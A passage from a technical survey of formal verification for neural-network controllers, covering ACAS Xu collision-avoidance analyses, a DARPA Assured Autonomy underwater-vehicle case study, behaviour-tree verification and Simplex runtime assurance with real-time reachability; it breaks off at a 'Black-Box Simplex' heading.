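NNV and nnenum both found all ten encounters safe. At first NNV could handle an uncertainty of only 100 feet in the ownship's position. In the later journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, both programs handled an uncertainty of 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards or back. nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours, roughly 800 times as long.

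NNV has to divide the starting positions into small regions in advance, while nnenum splits them only when necessary. To compute the aircraft's motion, NNV uses CORA on a nonlinear model with nine variables, while nnenum fits a linear approximation to simulations run within each small set. The papers don't describe any allowance for the error in this approximation, so nnenum's verdicts seem less rigorous than NNV's.

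In two encounters, the programs disagreed about an advisory at one step. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences caused the disagreements. In the tail chase, where a faster intruder approaches from behind, the differing advisory led the two simulations to end up as much as 1,100 feet apart, though both were safe.

These results cover only five networks and ten combinations of speed and heading.

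### Rounding the state

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover every encounter within the system's operating range. They analysed all 45 networks, with the ownship flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, the intruder at up to 1,200, and both on any heading. They assumed favourable conditions: both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly.

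They described each aircraft by its position and the two components of its velocity, which gives eight variables. While the ownship turns at a constant rate c, in radians per second, its velocity obeys

v̇ₓ = −c v_y, v̇_y = c vₓ.

This is a linear system, so a star set can follow one second of flight without error. The networks' inputs are harder to handle because they include distance and angle, which are nonlinear functions of position, so a star of positions doesn't become a star of network inputs.

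Bak and Tran avoided this difficulty by quantising the state. Before each decision, the modified system rounds the relative position, the heading and the two speeds to the nearest values on a grid, and gives the network only the rounded values. Every state within a grid cell therefore produces the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. No set has to pass through a network, so the number of layers and the type of activation function don't matter. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) had used this idea for open-loop properties.

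A safety proof obtained this way applies to a deployed system only if that system also rounds its inputs. The method needs a network with few inputs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Working backwards from a collision

The starting states surround the intruder at a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system becomes active. The collision states fill a circle with a radius of only 500 feet. Bak and Tran therefore began with the collisions and worked backwards:

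1. They placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, since only relative positions and headings matter. They divided the collision states into cells, stored each cell as a star set, and paired it with each advisory that could have come last.
2. The program moves the star back by one second under that advisory, using the matrix e^{−A}.
3. It finds the grid cells that the earlier star overlaps. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, it runs the corresponding network on every cell and keeps the cells where the output matches the advisory in step 2.
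4. If the output matches in every cell, the program continues with the whole star. Otherwise it cuts the star along the cell boundaries and continues with each matching piece.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no cells remain or one lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet. Such a cell is a valid starting state, so the quantised system is unsafe.

For example, suppose two aircraft fly straight towards each other, closing at 1,200 feet per second, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". If the gap is now between 0 and 500 feet, it was between 1,200 and 1,700 feet a second earlier. With cells 500 feet wide, the program runs the network for gaps of 1,250 and 1,750 feet. If the output is "strong right" for the first and "clear of conflict" for the second, only gaps from 1,500 to 1,700 feet could have led to this collision, and the search continues from those.

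If no branch of the search reaches a valid starting state, the quantised system is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve one of the cell sizes and start again. They argue that this eventually either proves a quantised system safe or finds a collision in the original. Such a collision is a real failure of the original networks in the flight model, but a safety proof covers only the quantised system.

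### The unsafe encounters

With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the full problem had 1,267,200 starting cells. Bak and Tran used a rented machine with 128 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the encounters it found.

They published four encounters in detail, including two from later searches over narrower speed ranges. The last column below, calculated from the published starting states, shows how close the aircraft would have come horizontally if neither had turned.

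| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | Final distance | Closest distance without turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crosses from the left | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | 309 ft | 490 ft |
| Intruder approaches from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | 254 ft | 4,300 ft |
| Fast ownship, vertical separation shrinking | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | 499 ft | 4,700 ft |
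| Slow intruder crosses from the right | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 157 s | 471 ft | Under 100 ft |

In the crossing from the left, the network outputs a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow ownship still ends up in the intruder's path. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve the problem. But in the same flight model, an immediate and sustained strong right turn would have kept the aircraft about 4,000 feet apart, so the choice of a weak turn was also part of the problem.

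The approach from behind is more worrying because the ownship has already left the intruder's path when the system orders a long right turn that brings it back. Designers usually judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces collisions across many simulated encounters. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

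The encounter with the fast ownship appears to be another such case. Without any turns, the aircraft would have passed each other after about 39 seconds, while still at different altitudes, and would have been more than ten miles apart when they lost vertical separation. Instead, a long right turn put the ownship on nearly the same heading as the intruder and brought the two together just as they reached the same altitude.

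In the encounter with the slow intruder, the system commands weak left turns for 86 seconds and then switches to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the relative positions of the aircraft have hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input the likely cause of the collision.

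They did not test the original lookup tables on these encounters, so their results do not show whether the fault came from the tables or from compressing them into networks. The networks are also an early research prototype, not the system in service, so the encounters are not evidence that any aircraft now flying is unsafe.

### Where a safety proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the quantised system safe by checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, a range that includes the encounter the search found at 964 feet per second. Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not make the system safe.

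The speeds in the successful proof have little practical relevance. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the speed of sound at 30,000 feet as 678 miles per hour, or about 994 feet per second, so at that altitude the proof covers only supersonic flight.

Like HyLAA, the analysis checks for collisions only at its time steps, which are one second apart. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Since the proof covers every starting position, the analysis would probably have caught a similar encounter in which a check fell while the aircraft were inside the zone, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to cover all times.

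The method needed far less computation than an earlier analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with smaller networks. That analysis took 227 processor-hours for one fixed pair of speeds. With the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the quantised ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, using at most about two hours of processor time. However, the HorizontalCAS method can also account for sensor errors, imprecise turns and pilot delay.

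### Comparison with random simulation

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations at a constant altitude, which produced about 1,700 collisions, and another 150 million with a changing altitude, which produced seven. None of the collisions involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second or an ownship faster than 452, so the simulations missed both the slow-intruder and fast-ownship cases. Because the simulations sampled the operating range evenly, the collision counts don't estimate how often collisions would happen in real traffic.

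The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) found about eight collisions per million simulations with a straight-flying intruder and 400 to 600 per million with one that turned constantly. They judged that fully verifying the original system, without rounding, was probably beyond the tools available at the time.

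### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a simplified collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

In the ARCH-COMP version, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below a descending ownship, with 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. An advisory usually leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations, so the teams can assume either the middle value or the worst one.

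Sasaki and colleagues report these results for CORA in 2026:

| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | Verified | Violated |
| −25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

Each result took less than a quarter of a second. CORA does not normally support systems that switch between several networks in discrete time, so its developers wrote a separate algorithm for this problem.

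When a violation occurs here, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so it does not mean that they collide. The networks may not be the cause of the violation either. Advisories allow an acceleration of at most a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, then even with this acceleration it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. No advisory could prevent a violation from that starting state, or from the same height with a descent rate of 28.5 feet per second.

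At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on the acceleration the pilot chooses. If the system orders a climb immediately, a pilot who accelerates at a quarter of gravity comes within 98 feet of the intruder's altitude, while one who accelerates at 7/24 of gravity, the middle value, stays about 103 feet above it.

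## An underwater vehicle in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

Much of the early work on NNV was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). One study from the programme applied closed-loop star-set analysis to an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. As in the ACAS Xu encounters, the controller's inputs depend nonlinearly on position.

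### What the programme asked for

The goal in DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* is "continual assurance" for vehicles with learned components. Engineers provisionally establish at design time that a system is safe, then monitor it and update that judgement while it operates.

Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, presented the plan as the programme's manager. It had four parts: design tools that included formal verification, runtime monitors, assurance cases and test vehicles. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. Neema also gave illustrative targets, including these:

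| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that design tools can analyse | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing overhead of monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials, relative to the current 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

The plan allowed four years, from May 2018 to April 2022. Vanderbilt's project ran from April 2018 to April 2022 with $7.4 million in funding, according to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. Gabor Karsai led it, with Taylor Johnson, Xenofon Koutsoukos, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey as co-leaders.

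### NNV's place in the toolchain

The project's main product was the ALC toolchain, which Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. An engineer draws the vehicle as a block diagram of hardware, ordinary software and learned components. The toolchain then generates skeleton code, runs simulations to collect data, trains the networks and records the data used to train each network. NNV is one of its verification tools, and a proof from NNV can serve as evidence in the assurance case.

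Such a proof covers only a stated set of inputs and a stated model. Koutsoukos's group therefore built monitors that check whether live sensor data still resemble the training data. One version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and generates several reconstructions of it. For each reconstruction, the monitor computes the error and finds p, the share of calibration examples with an error at least as large. It combines these values into a score,

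M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.

A single p of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.64, a single p of 0.01 gives 4.5, and two of 0.01 give 25. The monitor raises an alarm when high scores accumulate over time. In a simulated braking test, the training data included only light rain, and the monitor detected heavier rain as unfamiliar. An alarm means that the network's performance in training is no longer a good guide to how it will perform, though its output may still be correct.

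Karsai and colleagues also used NNV on a model of Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle. They checked a single control step and found no collision with the obstacle. The check covered the vehicle model and the network that sets speed and heading, but not the second network, which interprets sonar images.

### A model that star sets can handle

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, analysed many control steps instead of one. They began with a vehicle simulated in Gazebo, a robot simulator. Its controller receives the distance to an obstacle and the closest point of approach, which measures how near the vehicle will pass on its current course. A nonlinear formula converts the controller's four outputs into a desired heading change and speed. A conventional low-level controller then operates the vehicle.

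Manzanas Lopez and colleagues judged this system too complicated for reachability analysis, so they built a simpler version with four components.

| Component | In the simulator | In the verified model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Forward-looking sonar | ReLU network with 7 hidden layers of 10 neurons |
| Controller | ReLU network with 2 hidden layers of 32 neurons | The same network |
| Normalisation | Nonlinear formula | ReLU network with 3 hidden layers, 50 neurons in total |
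| Vehicle and low-level controller | Nonlinear dynamics | Linear model with 8 state variables |

Three of the model's four components are neural networks, but only the controller was a network in the simulator. The other two approximate functions that star sets cannot represent exactly. Replacing a function with a ReLU network makes exact analysis possible, but the analysis does not account for any difference between the network and the function. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not report how accurate either replacement network is.

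They fitted the linear vehicle model to recorded manoeuvres in the simulator. On a separate test run, the model's position differed from the simulated vehicle's by about 0.6 metres on average.

### How the stars move through the loop

Each control step represents one second. NNV starts with a star of possible vehicle states and proceeds as follows:

1. It multiplies the star by a matrix to get the vehicle's possible positions.
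2. It passes these through the sensor network with exact analysis, which gives the possible distances and closest points of approach.
3. It passes the resulting stars through the controller and then the normalisation network, again with exact analysis.
4. It applies the linear vehicle model to each star of commands, which gives the possible states one second later.
5. It encloses all these states in one box, checks the box against the unsafe set and starts the next step from it.

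Like the emergency-brake study, this analysis uses one box per step, so it can prove that the system is safe but not that it is unsafe. It has two more networks in the loop than that study.

### Four scenarios

The obstacle is a box with one-metre edges, and the vehicle must stay more than two metres from its centre. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose four starting points from simulated runs. The distances below follow from their published coordinates and headings, and the third column shows how close the vehicle would come if it never turned. The times are in seconds within the scenario; they did not report computing times.

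| Scenario | Starting distance | Closest distance without a turn | Verdict | Scenario time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor correction | 23.8 m | 8.2 m | Safe | 24 s |
| Immediate correction | 48.9 m | 0.4 m | Safe | 30 s |
| Close obstacle | 16.9 m | 3.6 m | Inconclusive | 11 s |
| New path | 30.9 m | 3.7 m | Safe | 29 s |

The vehicle had to turn to satisfy the property only in the immediate-correction scenario, so the proof for that scenario is the best evidence that the controller avoids obstacles. In the other two safe scenarios, the proof shows that the controller did not steer a safe vehicle into danger.

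In the new-path scenario, the vehicle turned so early that it stayed at least 12 metres from the obstacle. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that this wide detour may be undesirable. They attribute it to the training reward, which favoured keeping a distance from the obstacle while changing heading as little as possible.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues labelled the close-obstacle scenario unsafe because the computed set touched the unsafe region at the eleventh step, but they called the result inconclusive and did not report a concrete run that came within two metres. The obstacle was in the same place as in the new-path scenario, and the vehicle would have passed it at nearly the same distance if it had not turned, so the main difference was the vehicle's starting point, which was 14 metres closer.

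The starting set may also contain an error. Every state variable should have a range 0.0002 wide, but the published range for one variable in this scenario runs from −0.0443 to +0.0441, probably because the paper left out a minus sign. If the code had the same mistake, the range was over 400 times too wide, which could explain the inconclusive result.

### How far the proofs reach

The starting sets are small, at ±0.0001 in each of the eight variables. These variables come from fitting the model to data and have no direct physical meaning, so the ranges do not show how many metres of uncertainty the proofs allow.

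Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that the four scenarios generalise to any case with the same distance and closest point of approach, because those two numbers are the controller's only inputs. This claim is too strong, because although the controller would give the same first command, the vehicle's response also depends on its current motion.

The safety margin is also small compared with the model's error. The vehicle is two metres long, and the obstacle's corners are 0.7 metres from its centre. If the vehicle's position refers to its midpoint, keeping it two metres from the obstacle's centre leaves a gap of as little as 0.3 metres, half the model's average error. Checks also happen only once a second, so at the typical speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle could come about 0.15 metres inside the two-metre limit between them.

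The model has eight state variables, fewer than the 20 in Neema's illustrative target for Phase 1. The study also reports no computing times, so it gives little support for its claim that the method scales to real applications.

### What ran on a real vehicle

The whole study took place in software. The "actual" trajectories that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared with the reachable sets came from the simulator.

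In other parts of the project, teams from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman to integrate learned components and assurance tools into a demonstration underwater vehicle, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The vehicle's task was to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor without a map. DARPA reported large savings in time and energy but gave no figures. These savings came from the vehicle's greater autonomy, so they are not evidence about verification.

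Vanderbilt University's own demonstration used a small mobile robot that moves much like an underwater vehicle. The team also released a software package for the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle. The university's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes the package as an extension of existing simulators.

### The successor programme

In June 2022, DARPA invited proposals for a new programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), acknowledging that high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive" (DARPA, 2022). Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists Vanderbilt among the teams developing algorithms and among those developing ways to assure them. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the outside evaluator. The plan has three phases, starting in game environments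 and ending with a fully autonomous surveillance mission in a live exercise.

Vanderbilt's work on NNV continued with support from ANSR. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge contract FA8750-23-C-0518 in the NNV3 paper, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* identifies it as an ANSR contract.

The same contract supported work on behaviour trees, which robots use to choose actions. A tree runs from its root at regular intervals. Some nodes check conditions or perform actions, and others determine which node runs next. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that verifies these trees, including those in which a neural network makes some of the decisions.

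The main example with a network is a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the positions of the drone and its goal, then chooses one of four directions or no move. The two positions are given by four whole numbers from 0 to 9, which have only 10,000 combinations, so BehaVerify runs the network on all of them and stores the outputs in a table. A general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, then explores every possible behaviour of the drone. This method doesn't use star sets and is closer to Bak and Tran's rounding method, which also ran the network once per grid cell.

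Serbinowska and colleagues tested two networks, each with 1,000 hidden neurons. One made no errors on its training data, and the other made an error in about one in 2,000 cases.

| Property | Perfect network | Network with 99.95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never enters an obstacle | Proved, 0.87 s | Proved, 0.95 s |
| The drone always reaches its goal eventually, unless the goal is inside an obstacle | Proved, 9.24 s | Violated, 33.15 s |

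In the counterexample, the less accurate network kept choosing an action that made no progress, so the drone stopped short of its goal. A few wrong outputs were enough to cause a permanent failure because the drone received the same input at every step.

With the table, the network's size hardly matters, but the set of inputs must be small and finite. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) had tested this approach's limits in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*. On a larger grid with 6.25 million input combinations, they proved in 29 seconds that the drone avoided obstacles, but after an hour they stopped checking whether it reached its goals. For five ACAS Xu networks with 456,775 input combinations each, they stopped verification after ten minutes. They proposed using a neural network verifier to prove facts about each network and giving only those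 facts to nuXmv. NNV could serve as that verifier.

### Air Force and National Science Foundation support

The underwater study also acknowledges the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the National Science Foundation. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, whose authors include Bak and Johnson, acknowledges both agencies too. Its joint acknowledgement covers research by the developers of both NNV and nnenum but does not divide the grants between the tools. For NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues list two National Science Foundation grants and support from the Department of Energy.

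### Evidence of use in practice

Assured Autonomy produced public tools, as DARPA had promised. Its online portal includes the ALC toolchain and Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio*, an interface for exploring NNV. Neither entry lists an organisation that relies on the tools for a vehicle in service, so their availability is weak evidence of use.

DARPA's 2020 account is more informative about the first phase. Neema described progress on air, land and underwater vehicles but said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. The account is the programme's assessment of itself, and it gives no results for the illustrative targets he had set in 2017. Neema later joined Vanderbilt's faculty in August 2020 and remained at DARPA until September 2022, according to SoS-VO's *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense*.

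The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, published an entry titled *Assured Autonomy* in May 2022, just after the programme's planned end. It describes the programme's goals but contains no test results. Karsai, in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, summarised Vanderbilt's project with examples from image classifiers, a driving simulator and a small race car, none of which was a military vehicle in service.

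The clearest report of deployment comes from Serbinowska and colleagues, who have run code generated from behaviour trees verified with BehaVerify on real underwater vehicles and quadcopters. The proofs still depend on models of the environment, however, and the team does not report how often the real vehicles behaved as those models predicted.

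## Switching to a backup controller in time

Monitors like those in Vanderbilt's Assured Autonomy project can raise an alarm when conditions become unfamiliar, but the vehicle also needs a way to respond. Runtime assurance provides one by monitoring a system in operation and overriding the main controller before the system becomes unsafe. Bak and Johnson worked on one form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, before either turned to neural networks.

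### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented Simplex as a way to install new control software while a system keeps running. They demonstrated it on a chemical process used to make semiconductors. The architecture has three components:

- an unverified controller, which performs the task well but may contain errors;
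- a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the system safe;
- a decision module, which chooses in each control period which controller commands the plant.

Lui Sha made the general case for this design in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers sometimes develop several different versions of a piece of software to make it more reliable. In a set of slides about Sha's paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo reports that this diversity can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. The key is a simple, reliable core that performs the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

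A program can, for example, run a fast but unverified sorting routine, check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and fall back on a slow, verified routine if the check fails. Control is harder because a bad command can't be taken back once the plant has acted on it, so the decision module has to judge each command in advance.

### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from that state on. Some safe states are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 4 m/s with brakes that slow it at 4 m/s² needs 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but the backup controller can no longer prevent a crash.

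Suppose the decision module acts every 0.1 seconds and the unverified controller can accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared. In one more period the car could travel 0.41 metres and reach 4.2 metres per second, from which it needs 2.205 metres to stop. The total is 2.615 metres. If the wall is closer than that, the module has to switch to the brakes now.

The safety proof for Simplex is a short induction. The system starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup controller can keep it safe. The decision module accepts an unverified command only after showing that the system will stay safe during the next period and end it in another recoverable state. Otherwise the backup controller takes over from the current state, which is still recoverable. The proof makes no assumption about the unverified controller, which could be a neural network. It depends on the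 backup controller, the decision module, an accurate plant model, working sensors and a computer that keeps running.

The last assumption fails if a system crash also disables the backup. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, point out that this could happen in several early Simplex designs, which ran all three components on one processor and operating system. Later designs put the trusted components on separate hardware. Jagtap and colleagues kept a single processor and added a timer that restarts the whole computer if a trusted component misses its deadline. The actuators hold their last command during a restart, so the decision module has to check that the state will be recoverable both after one control period and after one period plus a restart. Fewer states pass this check when restarts take longer.

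### The ellipsoid test

One formula gives the recoverable states of a car braking in a straight line. For a linear plant with many variables, ẋ = Ax + Bu, Seto and Sha computed a subset of the recoverable states in advance. They looked for a backup controller u = Kx and a matrix P such that xᵀPx always decreases under that controller, and every safety limit holds wherever xᵀPx < 1. The states that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid, and the state cannot leave it under the backup controller because xᵀPx only decreases.

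The quantity xᵀPx decreases if the matrix

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)

is negative definite, which means that multiplying it by any nonzero vector on both sides gives a negative number. The unknowns K and P multiply each other here, but substituting Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ turns the condition into

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ negative definite,

which is linear in Q and Y. Standard solvers handle such linear matrix inequalities efficiently and can find the largest suitable ellipsoid.

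The resulting test is safe but often switches too early. In their 2014 talk *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues identified several reasons for this.

One is saturation. A motor has a maximum force, and the ellipsoid includes only states in which the backup controller commands a force within that limit. In a simplified balancing problem, let x be the tilt of an unstable object with ẋ = x + u, where the motor's push u can be at most 1 in either direction. The backup controller u = −2x stays within the motor's limit for tilts up to 0.5, so the one-dimensional "ellipsoid" runs from −0.5 to 0.5. But at x = 0.8 the motor pushes with its full force of 1, and the tilt still shrinks. Every tilt below 1 is recoverable, so the test misses half of the recoverable states. A gentler controller would widen the interval but restore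 balance more slowly.

The shape is another reason. If the recoverable states filled a box, the largest ball inside it would cover 79% of the box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.25% in ten.

The offline test also needs a buffer to allow for the worst command the unverified controller could give in the next period. In the car example, this means always switching at 2.615 metres. A module that checks the controller's actual command can wait until 2.4 metres if the controller is about to coast, and until 2 metres if it is already braking fully.

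Other offline methods avoid the ellipsoid but have their own problems. Engineers can simulate the backup controller from every point on a grid and record which points are recoverable. Bak and colleagues calculated that this would take 317 million years with 100 values for each of 11 variables and a microsecond per simulation. An hour of simulation would allow only about seven values per variable, or one every 51 degrees for an angle. The actual state may also fall between grid points. Reachability tools can cover the gaps, but their results take up a lot of memory. For one nine-variable model, the tool Flow* produced about 300 KB per time step, too much for many embedded computers. Yang, Islam and colleagues instead find recoverable regions with barrier certificates, functions that prove a system never crosses a certain boundary.

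### The combined test

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, combined the ellipsoid with a calculation made while the system runs. They presented the work at the Real-Time Systems Symposium (RTSS) in December 2014. The system may leave the ellipsoid as long as the backup controller can bring it back safely. In each control period, the decision module does the following:

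1. It computes where the plant could be at the end of the next period under the command that the unverified controller has actually given.
2. From there, it computes the states the plant could reach under the backup controller over a short horizon.
3. It accepts the command if none of these states violates a safety limit and all possible runs are inside the ellipsoid at some moment before the horizon ends. Otherwise it switches to the backup controller.

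The calculation can stop at the ellipsoid because the offline proof covers everything that happens afterwards. A fully online test would have to follow the backup controller forever.

In the balancing example, a tilt of 0.8 falls to 0.5 in 0.92 units of time, so it passes the test with a horizon of 1. The horizon excludes some recoverable states, such as a tilt of 0.95, which needs 2.3 units. The time needed grows without limit as the tilt approaches 1. With a period of 0.1, the limits are as follows.

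| Test | Largest tilt allowed after the period | Largest tilt at which the unverified controller can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, worst possible command | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Combined, command is a full push the wrong way | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Combined, command is no push | 0.82 | 0.74 |

### Growing a box face by face

Existing reachability tools were too slow and unpredictable to run inside a control loop, so Bak and colleagues wrote their own algorithm. It stores the possible states as a box with sides parallel to the axes, rather than a star set. A box takes only two numbers per variable, but it loses any relationship between the variables. The user supplies a function that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere in a given box. This approach works for both linear and nonlinear plants.

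The algorithm extends an older technique called face lifting. To advance the box by roughly a chosen time step, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each face of the box, it calculates how far the face could move during the step. A face may move outwards or inwards.
2. It marks out a strip of that width next to the face, called its neighbourhood.
3. It bounds the rates of change again over the whole neighbourhood, since states there may move faster than states on the face. If the estimated width has doubled, or an inward movement has become an outward one, it builds a new neighbourhood.
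4. It finds the earliest time at which any face could leave its neighbourhood, and moves every face forward by that much time.

These steps repeat until the box has covered the whole horizon. The number of repetitions is limited because each one covers at least half of the chosen time step. Step 3 also ends, since a bounded rate can double only a finite number of times.

The algorithm then halves the time step and repeats the computation, continuing this way until the deadline. Each completed pass gives an over-approximation, so one favourable result is enough to accept the command. If no pass gives a favourable result by the deadline, the decision module switches to the backup controller. This switch may be unnecessary, but it is safe because the module has already established that the current state is recoverable.

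The car example shows the effect of smaller steps. Suppose the wall is 3 metres away, and the car accelerates for one period, reaches 4.2 metres per second, and then brakes. The outer face of the box moves at the highest speed possible during each step, so the algorithm treats the car as slowing down only between steps. The figures below use this simplification and include the 0.41 metres the car travels before braking.

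| Time step while braking | Upper bound on total distance | Shown to stop within 3 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 s | 4.82 m | No |
| 0.525 s | 3.72 m | No |
| 0.263 s | 3.17 m | No |
| 0.131 s | 2.89 m | Yes |
| Exact value | 2.615 m | Yes |

If the deadline comes after three passes, the car brakes earlier than it has to, because a fourth pass would let the unverified controller keep control for another period.

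For a plant with several variables, enclosing a rotating set in boxes builds up error that smaller steps don't remove, as in the oscillator example. Bak and colleagues accepted poor accuracy over long periods in exchange for speed, which is reasonable when the calculation only has to reach the ellipsoid.

### Results on the pendulum

The test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart whose motor has limited force. It has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the rod's angle and rate of rotation. Seto and Sha had used the same system for the ellipsoid test. Bak and colleagues divided the state space into a grid and counted the points at which each test would let the unverified controller continue.

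They reported a gain of 227% over the ellipsoid test. Simulating the backup controller, which approximates the best result any test could achieve, gave a gain of 247%. Published descriptions of the 227% figure differ. The conference paper calls the usable region 227% larger, which would make it 3.27 times the original size, while the journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), calls it "over twice as large", which suggests a ratio of 2.27. Under either reading, the combined test allowed between 92% and 94% of the states that simulation found recoverable, while the ellipsoid test allowed at most 40%.

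This is good evidence that the ellipsoid test is very cautious on this system and that the online calculation removes most of the unnecessary caution. However, it comes from only one system with four variables. The count also gives every grid point equal weight, so it does not show how much less often a real pendulum would switch. If the controller keeps the rod nearly upright, the pendulum's state might rarely leave the ellipsoid anyway.

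Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2017) note in *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* that the ellipsoid test originally assumed a plant without disturbances. Their monitor checks whether any sequence of commands could keep a linear plant safe despite disturbances such as wind. It does most of the computation in advance and requires no knowledge of how the controller works. However, a favourable result shows only that a safe sequence exists, and the controller in use may not choose it.

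### Running on small processors

For the journal version, the team ran the algorithm on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, and described this as the first real-time reachability calculation for hybrid systems on embedded hardware. These tests support the claim that the method doesn't need a desktop computer.

An algorithm that keeps improving its answer until the deadline can still be a problem in a hard real-time system, where a late answer counts as a failure. Engineers need a guaranteed limit on each task's running time before they can schedule it. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) developed a version with such a limit, called the worst-case execution time (WCET). A single setting controls both the precision and the maximum number of repetitions, so a program could choose the precision according to the time available.

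The lowest guaranteed maximum that Lübke and Schupp obtained for the calculation time was 32.861 milliseconds, on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor. That would fit into the car's 100-millisecond period, but not into the 20-millisecond period of the cart-and-pole controller in ARCH-COMP. A typical calculation may be much faster than this maximum. They presented the work as still in progress.

### Black-Box Simplex

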